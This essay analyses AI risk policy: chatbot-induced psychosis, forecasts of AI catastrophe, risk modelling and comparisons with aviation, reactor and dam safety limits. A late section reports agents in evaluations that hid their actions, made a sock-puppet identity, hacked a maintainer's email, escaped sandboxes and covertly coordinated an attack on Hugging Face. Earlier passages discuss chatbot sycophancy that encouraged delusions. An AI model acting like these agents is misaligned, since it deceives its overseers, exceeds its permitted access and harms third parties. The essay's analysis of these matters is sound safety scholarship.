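Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) replied in the same journal that these poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many are not attempts and many attempts involve other methods. Other national data showed no comparable rise. In a *Health Affairs* review, Soumerai and colleagues (2024) sided with the first study, concluding that the warnings were followed by less care and more suicidal behavior. Soumerai also co-wrote that study, so the review is not entirely independent. The fall in treatment is well established, but the rise in suicide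 attempts is still disputed.

The precedent of the antidepressant warning is a good argument against frightening labels and blanket bans on chatbots, particularly for people who have no other help, but a weaker one against testing. The FDA's warning couldn't make the drugs themselves safer, so it could help only by changing who took them and how closely doctors monitored patients. A developer can change the chatbot itself. GPT-5.4 endorses delusions far less often than GPT-4o did, and nobody had to stop using ChatGPT for that to happen. Antidepressants had also passed controlled trials before doctors could prescribe them, while general-purpose chatbots have not passed such trials.

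### Automated cars

Altman himself has compared ChatGPT with a car, though to attack a competitor. In January 2026 Elon Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman replied that almost a billion people use it and that some "may be in very fragile mental states". He added that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system from Musk's company Tesla, NDTV reported. He judged Autopilot "far from a safe thing for Tesla to have released" based on his own ride, according to TechRadar. Altman evidently accepts that some products need to be safer before release, even if many customers like them.

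To judge whether Autopilot was too dangerous, we need to know not only how many people died using it, but also how far people drove with it and how many would have died driving without it. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report (Kalra and Groves, 2017), modeled this comparison for fully automated cars. It found that releasing cars slightly safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones, in some scenarios hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This is because people keep dying in ordinary cars during the wait, and automated cars can improve faster once they are on the road.

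Crash data now support part of the argument. Over 127 million miles up to September 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo reported that its cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries, than human drivers in the same cities. These are the company's own figures, and the cars haven't yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. US drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause only one or two deaths over that distance.

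The argument works for self-driving cars because they replace a known danger and their failures can be counted reliably, but neither is true of chatbots. A robotaxi replaces a human driver with a measured crash rate, while a chatbot may replace a therapist, a friend, a web search or nothing at all. In the French and Canadian trials, ordinary life and a random fellow student were better for loneliness than the chatbot. Crashes can be counted because they leave wreckage and police reports, and regulators can act on them. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits within about three weeks.

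### Where the four conditions come from

Suppose each of *N* users gets a benefit *b* and has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L*. The total expected gain is *N*(*b* − *pL*), which is positive when *b* exceeds *pL*. A rare failure has a small *p*, so by this argument a modest benefit can justify risking quite a serious loss.

The expected number of failures is an average, and actual totals stay close to it only if failures are independent. If a billion users each face an independent risk of one in 100,000 per year, the expected number of failures is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100. The total would fall between 9,700 and 10,300 in almost every year, so society could plan for the cost and compensate the victims. But if one hidden flaw can harm everyone at once, the total could be zero for years and then enormous.

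The loss must also be limited. A small probability of failure, *p*, keeps the expected loss, *pL*, small only if the loss *L* is not too large. A failure that kills the users also eliminates the benefits they would have enjoyed later.

People learn *p* by counting failures, so they must notice failures in time. Noticing them also lets a developer limit the total. If 10,000 failures occur in the first year and the developer halves the rate every year, the total stays below 20,000. If nobody notices and the rate stays the same, the total reaches 500,000 after 50 years.

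Finally, the formula combines benefits and losses even when they fall on different people. This is easy to defend when they fall on the same person, because a well-informed user would accept the gamble if *b* is larger than *pL*. A bystander who gets no benefit has only the expected loss, *pL*, and has no reason to accept it, however small. But a pedestrian who has never ridden in a robotaxi still benefits if it is less likely to hit them than the human driver it replaces.

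### How chatbots measure up

Failures are mostly independent, since one user's delusion doesn't normally cause another's, but a bad update, like the sycophantic one of April 2025, can affect a whole user base at once because everyone uses the same few models. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update raises everyone's risk a hundredfold. In a normal year 10,000 people would have an episode, and in a bad year a million would. About half of the long-run harm would come from bad years, but five years of observation would probably not include one.

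Chatbot psychosis clearly meets the condition that the loss be limited. At worst, the user dies, sometimes along with someone else, but most people survive and can get treatment.

OpenAI had no release test for responses to delusions until about 17 months after GPT-4o came out. Its later models did much better, so the harm was correctable, but too late for some users. Researchers were slow, too. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant papers, only seven of which focused on AI psychosis.

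The trials that support the benefit are poor at detecting harm. An earlier review, cited by the American Academy, found only two trials that explicitly monitored adverse events. Diel and colleagues add that reviews of benefit mostly cover supervised tools built for mental health, while the reports of severe harm mostly involve people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. A favorable trial of a supervised therapy chatbot therefore can't offset a report of someone who became delusional while talking to ChatGPT for months.

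**Choice and shared benefit.** A healthy adult who uses a chatbot for work and has read about the risk meets this condition, but many of the people harmed do not. Psychosis damages the judgment a person needs to decide whether to keep using the chatbot, so even an adult who chose sensibly at first may be unable to reconsider later.

Chatbots can also change what people choose. Shi and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this over a longer period, in trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it encourage a relationship with the user more or less strongly. At first, people rated the versions that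 encouraged a relationship as 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but after 20 sessions the advantage had shrunk to four. Users also became sadder about parting from the model, and four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological health. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people are benefiting.

Minors are a harder case for the "treat adults like adults" principle. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and allege that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach", according to PolitiFact. A 16-year-old can't accept that risk as an adult can, and parents can't accept it for their child if they don't know about the conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month and, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted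 contact. Both measures make someone other than the user more likely to notice a problem, but a parent has to set up the controls, and the contact feature works only for adults who choose to name someone.

Third parties have not chosen to take the risk. If the allegations about the former tech worker who killed his mother are true, the chatbot he was using put her at risk too. Robotaxis seem to reduce crashes overall, but no evidence suggests that chatbots reduce violence against bystanders overall, so the exception for pedestrians doesn't apply.

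The argument therefore justifies letting informed adults use chatbots that sometimes fail while developers count and fix the failures, but it doesn't justify releasing a model without testing for a harm the developer already knows about. It also allows different rules for different people. OpenAI's plan to relax restrictions only for verified adults partly does this, although age verification can't identify an adult who is becoming psychotic.

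### Why the argument fails for extinction

Suppose, only as an illustration, that advanced AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in any given year. That sounds rare, and in a typical year this would not happen.

| | Harm to 1 in 100,000 of a billion users each year | 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected toll in the first year | 10,000 injured | 8 million dead |
| Most likely toll in the first year | About 10,000 injured | None |
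| After 50 years at the same risk | About 500,000 injuries | About a 5% chance that everyone has died |
| Cases to learn from each year | Thousands | None |

If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, the expected toll among eight billion people is 8 million deaths a year, several times the number who die on the world's roads. The chance of surviving 50 years is 0.999 to the 50th power, or about 0.951, so the chance of extinction in that time is 4.9%. Over 100 years, it is 9.5%.

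Experience would hardly help anyone find out whether the risk was real. Someone might start out thinking that a yearly risk of 0.1% and a risk of zero are equally likely. After 50 years without a catastrophe, they should lower the probability of the 0.1% risk only from 50% to about 49%, because 50 quiet years are likely either way. A chatbot developer would have half a million cases to study over the same period.

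A defender could answer that the danger may be temporary. If the yearly risk of extinction started at 0.1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed about 0.2%. But developers reduce chatbot harm by studying failures and checking whether the next model has fewer. They would have to reduce the risk of extinction without ever seeing the failure itself.

Companies could learn from smaller incidents instead of those failures. OpenAI tightened its rules after a research model gained limited internet access, just as an airline might after a near miss. This is the best hope of learning in time, but companies have to report incidents and act on them. It also works only if dangerous systems fail in small ways first. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause serious harm would give no warning.

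The benefits of advanced AI might still outweigh the risk, and economists have modeled the tradeoff between faster growth and extinction. But anyone who makes that case must defend the size of the risk and explain why a few companies may take it on everyone else's behalf. Showing that failure is rare is not enough, because extinction would kill billions of people who never accepted the risk and leave nobody to correct the mistake.

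## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can the estimates guide policy?

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity, or take control from it, range from well under 1% this century to 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. They are too far apart for a regulator to use them to decide how strict a rule should be. The estimates are still useful, because some precautions make sense at almost any figure in that range, and because the forecasts show which assumptions people disagree about.

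### Two routes to catastrophe

One route to catastrophe is misuse, where people use AI to carry out an attack they couldn't otherwise manage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. An attacker would still need materials, and it is unclear how much that would hinder them. In one cybersecurity competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their cyber operations. Defenders can use it too, and nobody knows whether they or the attackers will gain more.

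The other route is loss of control, which doesn't require a malicious person. AI systems would pursue a goal that nobody intended, and people would be unable to stop them. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for this: the systems can undermine human control, they tend to do so, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Unintended goals can arise in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. A similar mistake could be very dangerous in a system that runs critical infrastructure and can hide what it is doing.

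### Surveys and a forecasting tournament

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who thought each researcher equally likely to be right should put the probability at 16%, even though half of them said 5% or less. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

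These answers depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of about 50% to almost the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that asking the researchers in two different ways when machines would match human workers produced median dates more than 69 years apart. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey and the preoccupation with speculative dangers behind it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings make the method look less robust than it is.

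AI researchers also have no special training in forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants worked together from June to October 2022, with incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other.

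At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.1%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*.

### The newest forecasts

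Forecasters have since tried to separate the danger of AI from the speed of its progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the same institute asked its standing panel about a catastrophe of that size caused directly by AI. The panel answered for two imagined worlds. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

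| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about 12 before 2030. So two people who agree about how dangerous a given AI system would be can give very different forecasts if one expects that system much sooner.

The panel agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's governance framework and California's SB 53 is also roughly 50 deaths, so forecasters think the kind of event these rules are meant to prevent will probably happen.

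*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates for large disasters. The researchers surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see everyone else's, and revise their own over several rounds. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

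But "catastrophic" in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. US policy values preventing one death at about $10 million, so $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the study's threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarize beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

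In November 2026, Paul Christiano made the most alarming recent forecast by a prominent researcher. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, once headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that not even the US president could stop them. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he also thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, which would still fall short of extinction.

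In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he puts the risk of a takeover within three years near 50% if the laboratories take no proactive steps. He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms immediately, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

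Other researchers have given higher estimates. In the skeptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) mentions that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because of that assumption, comparing Williams's figure directly with forecasts of what will actually happen exaggerates the disagreement. Even so, the gap between Christiano's estimate and that of the median expert on the institute's panel is far too large for differences in wording to explain.

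Bengio and colleagues, with help from over 100 experts, gave no probability of losing control of AI. They wrote that some experts consider even extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the abilities needed to escape human control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. They judged that the systems of late 2025 did not yet have those abilities.

An estimate can also spread without new evidence. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the 2023 survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. They think the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Anyone who cited the models as independent support for those polls would be counting the same opinions twice.

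### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They say that a state owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that nobody can justify any of these estimates.

An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's accident risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Statisticians call that group a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no suitable one for AI. We can learn almost nothing from the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extending the trend in deaths that AI has already caused would probably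 give a tiny risk, but that estimate would describe today's technology and not the future systems people fear.

With a good theory, researchers can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. No large asteroid has hit a city, but astronomers can use records of thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones to estimate the risk. The danger from AI, however, depends on inventions nobody has made and on how governments respond, and no tested theory covers either.

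That leaves the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor show that even a forecaster with a good record can make huge errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, and the other does the same except for never going below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one event in 100, and the difference barely affects their scores. Finding out with 95% confidence which forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

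This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose the second forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. A test of only rare events would therefore expose the error fairly quickly. But it would show only that this person overestimates the probability of the kind of events tested, and extinction from AI might be different.

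The tournament's results so far support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%. Forecasters also disagreed widely within each group. Among the AI experts, for example, a quarter put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

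Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They admit there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they leave these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict AI.

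### Having no number is also a choice

A government that lets companies release more and more powerful models has decided that the risk is acceptable, even if it never states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can know this if the risk is so uncertain. To hold their view, they must judge that the risk is lower without restrictions, though they don't need an exact probability. Putting the burden of proof on people who favor restrictions determines which policy prevails when the evidence is poor, but it doesn't provide evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's own judgment.

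It isn't clear that words express such judgments better than numbers do. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign that people misunderstand numbers. But without the number, listeners would have learned only that a senior regulator was optimistic, and nobody could have objected that a 15% chance of disaster is terrifying.

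A decision may also be the same across most of the range. Suppose a testing program would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, and compare the lives it would save on average:

- at the superforecasters' 0.38%, about 3 million;
- at the AI experts' 3%, 24 million;
- at one in a million, 800.

If the program cost $1 billion and each life is valued at $10 million, it would need to save 100 lives to be worthwhile, which it would do under all three estimates. The assumption that it cuts the risk by a tenth is also a guess, but even a much less effective program would be worthwhile under the two higher estimates. A halt to AI development lasting many years would cost far more, and whether it was worthwhile could depend on which estimate is right.

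Narayanan and Kapoor would accept the first kind of measure, since they favor policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The main disagreement is about expensive restrictions. Some people would decide on these without using probabilities, by planning for the worst case.

Another comment on the essay raises a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, people would try to deflect it, so the chance of an impact might be low. It would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. A 3% chance of extinction from AI may likewise assume that governments will do a great deal to prevent it. A government choosing a policy therefore needs two estimates, one with the policy and one without. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for something like this, and the number of risks above the 10% line fell from 18 to five when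 the experts assumed practical safeguards. The experts may be wrong about both situations, but this is the kind of comparison a government needs.

### Risk models

Instead of asking for a single overall probability, analysts can break a disaster into steps. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define a risk model as a set of scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to the harm, combined with estimates of how likely and how harmful each scenario is. They stress that the tests companies run today measure only what an AI model can do. A high score on a hacking test is one input to a risk model, but the estimated risk also depends on who wants to attack, which targets they choose and how well those targets defend themselves.

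Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the success rate, the expected damage rises to $600 million. A critic who thinks AI won't raise the success rate can dispute that specific assumption, and readers can see that removing it lowers the estimate to $200 million.

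But someone still has to estimate the numbers. The research organization SaferAI, where most of these researchers work, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It asked cybersecurity experts, for example, how likely an attacker was to complete a certain step with help from an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Experts estimated only one scenario in full, which took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. SaferAI also tried using language models as a cheaper source of estimates. All these estimates are still guesses, although a specialist may find it easier to judge one step of an attack than the risk to humanity as a whole.

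Small disagreements grow when a model multiplies many guesses. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 3% chance. At 70% per step, it has a 17% chance. Multiplying also assumes the steps are independent. If an attacker skilled enough for the first step can always complete the rest, the chance is 50%, not 3%. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

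The method is most promising for cyberattacks, because past attacks provide some of the numbers. It is much harder to apply to loss of control, because the later steps have never happened. An expert who estimates the chance that an AI system would survive every attempt to shut it down is relying largely on judgment, much as the survey respondents did.

### Is chatbot psychosis evidence of a larger danger?

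Perhaps present failures can tell us something that forecasts cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI psychosis matters to the question of extinction, for a reason that has little to do with how many people it harms. Their argument on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has roughly five steps:

1. Chatbots can explain why nobody should encourage a delusion, and how to avoid doing so.
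2. In long conversations with vulnerable users, they encourage delusions anyway.
3. Developers spent months trying to stop this, despite terrible publicity, and did not succeed.
4. Training therefore doesn't reliably give a model the goals its developers want, even when the model can describe those goals perfectly.
5. A vastly more capable model with the wrong goals would be catastrophic.

They compare the chatbot to a man called John, who agrees that flattering friends on the edge of psychosis is harmful but regularly does it. Nobody should give John great power, however well he treats his other friends, and even if the friends he flattered would have become ill without him. The argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on proof that chatbots cause psychosis, which researchers don't have.

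The gap between a chatbot's knowledge and its conduct is real, but a chatbot may also fail to recognize the situation it is in. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Allan Brooks, who escaped a delusion partly by asking a second chatbot, which immediately identified the first one's claims as baseless. New York Times journalists tested the second chatbot and found that it could slip into the same behavior. In the simulated month that Sterna and colleagues ran, GPT-4o was slow to detect a mental-health problem, which looks like a failure of recognition. GPT-5.1 detected the problem earlier but never suggested a break, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account better.

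Their third step holds up less well now. They wrote in August 2025, when OpenAI had just reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of the prompts in one test, down from 14.5%, but users could still find plenty of flattery. The later GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed delusions on DelusionEval, so the behavior can be corrected, although some other companies' models still endorse delusions often.

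Yudkowsky and Soares expected this, writing that companies would probably find patches and that the underlying strangeness would reappear elsewhere. The later fixes therefore don't refute them, but their prediction also limits how much the original failure can support them. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the theory that current training methods produce dangerously alien goals. If months of hard-to-fix sycophancy were 80% likely under that theory and 60% likely if the cause was an ordinary training mistake, observing it should raise that estimate only to about 13%.

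An ordinary mistake explains GPT-4o's flattery quite well. Yudkowsky and Soares summarize the root problem as "you don't get what you train for", but when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval in April 2025, it got more or less what it had unknowingly rewarded. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mistake goal misspecification. It could be disastrous in a more powerful system, but a developer can often correct it once someone notices the bad behavior, as OpenAI largely did.

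The biggest gap is between the fourth step and the fifth. A chatbot can flatter someone one reply at a time without any plan, whereas a system trying to escape human control would have to pursue a goal over a long period, conceal this and overcome people's attempts to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that chatbots did not seem strategic about causing psychosis. For instance, ChatGPT did not persuade a deluded hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to talk to it. AI psychosis is therefore some evidence that developers can't fully control what a model tends to do, but almost no evidence about whether a model could defeat them.

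### AI agents outside their test environments

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did several things much more strategic than flattery. Field recounts an example from Christiano's lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second identity to argue that the change was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email.

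*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It later emerged that the agents had covertly cooperated before the attack, and members of Congress demanded an urgent investigation.

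OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses show that a leading company can stop when it sees a problem, but both were short, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

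The UN Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, examined the Hugging Face attack. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take the uncertainty as evidence that control would last.

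These incidents are better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument than AI psychosis is, because the agents deceived people and worked around obstacles. They also cast some doubt on the reassurance from February that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. But the agents were a long way from a takeover. In the GitHub case, the agent was still trying to complete the task it had been given, and nothing in Christiano's account suggests it was trying to gain lasting power. People also stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

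Nobody can calculate a rate from a handful of incidents without knowing how many agents ran under similar conditions. If companies published that number along with every escape, risk modelers could use observed frequencies in place of some of their guesses about the early steps of a loss of control, such as leaving a test environment or deceiving a supervisor. Estimates of the later steps would still depend on judgment, but regulators wouldn't have to wait for agreement on those. A rising rate of escapes would be a good reason to demand stronger safeguards whether the chance of extinction is 0.38% or 10%.

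## What would AI have to show under the rules for aircraft, reactors and dams?

Under limits like those for US reactors and dams, developers would have to show that the yearly chance of AI causing human extinction was no higher than about one in a million. Nobody can show that today. Even the superforecasters' estimate, one of the lower ones, implies a yearly chance about 50 times that limit. Critics of the comparison reply that engineers base their small probabilities on failure records and well-understood physics, while the numbers for AI would be made up.

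### How each industry sets its limit

Aviation regulators require worse failures to be rarer. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), allows failures that cause passengers physical distress to occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. For failures that kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. For "catastrophic" failures, which kill two or more people and usually destroy the plane, it is about once in a billion hours.

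According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the billion comes from the goal for all of a plane's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large plane has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen only once in a billion hours on average. If 1,000 planes of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure exactly at that limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening to any of them.

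No manufacturer can test a plane for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers combine the failure rates of parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a component fails once in 100,000 flight hours, but this is catastrophic only if another component has already failed unnoticed. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, the chance of both is one in a billion per flight hour. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the manufacturer must also look for common causes, such as a fire or a design error that would disable both components. Even when the calculated chance is low enough, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, and the FAA won't accept a calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

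Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. A parallel goal covers deaths from cancer. To check a plant against these goals, NRC staff look at how often two events that could lead to such deaths would happen. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000.

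An NRC advisory committee had proposed the core figure in 1980 as a limit on large-scale melting of the fuel. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melting was much rarer than that, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures were too hard to calculate. It therefore wanted a separate limit on releases, so that a plant would have to contain an accident as well as prevent one.

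For dams, the tolerable chance of failure falls as the possible death toll rises. The Bureau of Reclamation owns 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious damage. Under its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), a dam that could kill up to 10 people should have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. For larger tolls, the guideline is 0.001 expected deaths a year, which allows a chance of 1 in 100,000 for 100 deaths and 1 in a million for 1,000. Above 1,000 deaths, the allowed chance stays at 1 in a million.

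Suppose a dam has a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of a flood failure that would kill 200 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an erosion failure that would kill 50. The total chance of failure is 3 in 100,000 a year, well within the basic limit of 1 in 10,000. But the expected toll is 0.0045 deaths a year (0.004 from flood and 0.0005 from erosion), more than four times the guideline, so Reclamation would have good reason to strengthen the dam or study it further. It would not automatically close the dam, because it considers its estimates too inexact for a rigid cut-off.

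Reclamation stops at 1 in a million because money spent making a very safe dam even safer could do more good at a riskier one. For levees, the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE, 2019) requires close scrutiny of any case where a breach would kill 1,000 or more people but is estimated to have a yearly chance of 1 in a million or less, because methods for estimating such low probabilities are limited.

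### Applying the limits to extinction

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. An American's yearly risk of dying in an accident is about 1 in 2,000. The reactor goal allows 0.1% of that, so it would limit the yearly chance of extinction to about 1 in 2 million. The limit would be the same if only 100 people were at risk and all of them would die, because the goal applies to each individual's risk, regardless of how many people die together.

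The dam guideline sets a lower limit on risk when more people could die together, but only up to a point. As written, it would allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year, twice as much as the reactor goal. Someone who thinks the limit should keep falling could apply the figure of 0.001 expected deaths to all eight billion people. Dividing 0.001 by eight billion gives a limit of 1 in 8 trillion a year, four million times stricter than the reactor goal. No regulator uses that limit, and Reclamation deliberately stopped lowering its own long before that point.

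The aircraft limit is the most lenient of the three if it covers a single AI system that runs nonstop. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a limit of one in a billion per hour comes to about 1 in 114,000 a year. But the FAA chose its limit for a vehicle that carries a few hundred people. If 1,000 AI systems each had that yearly chance of causing extinction, the combined chance would be almost 0.9% a year.

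To compare these limits with the 2022 tournament's forecasts, we convert the forecasts to yearly figures. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600.

| Rule | Yearly chance of extinction it would allow | Expected deaths a year at the limit | Superforecasters' estimate exceeds it by | AI experts' estimate exceeds it by |
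|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, one system running nonstop | 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 | 6 times | 44 times |
| Dams, as written | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 50 times | 380 times |
| Reactors | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | 100 times | 770 times |
| Dams, with the line extended | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 | 390 million times | 3 billion times |

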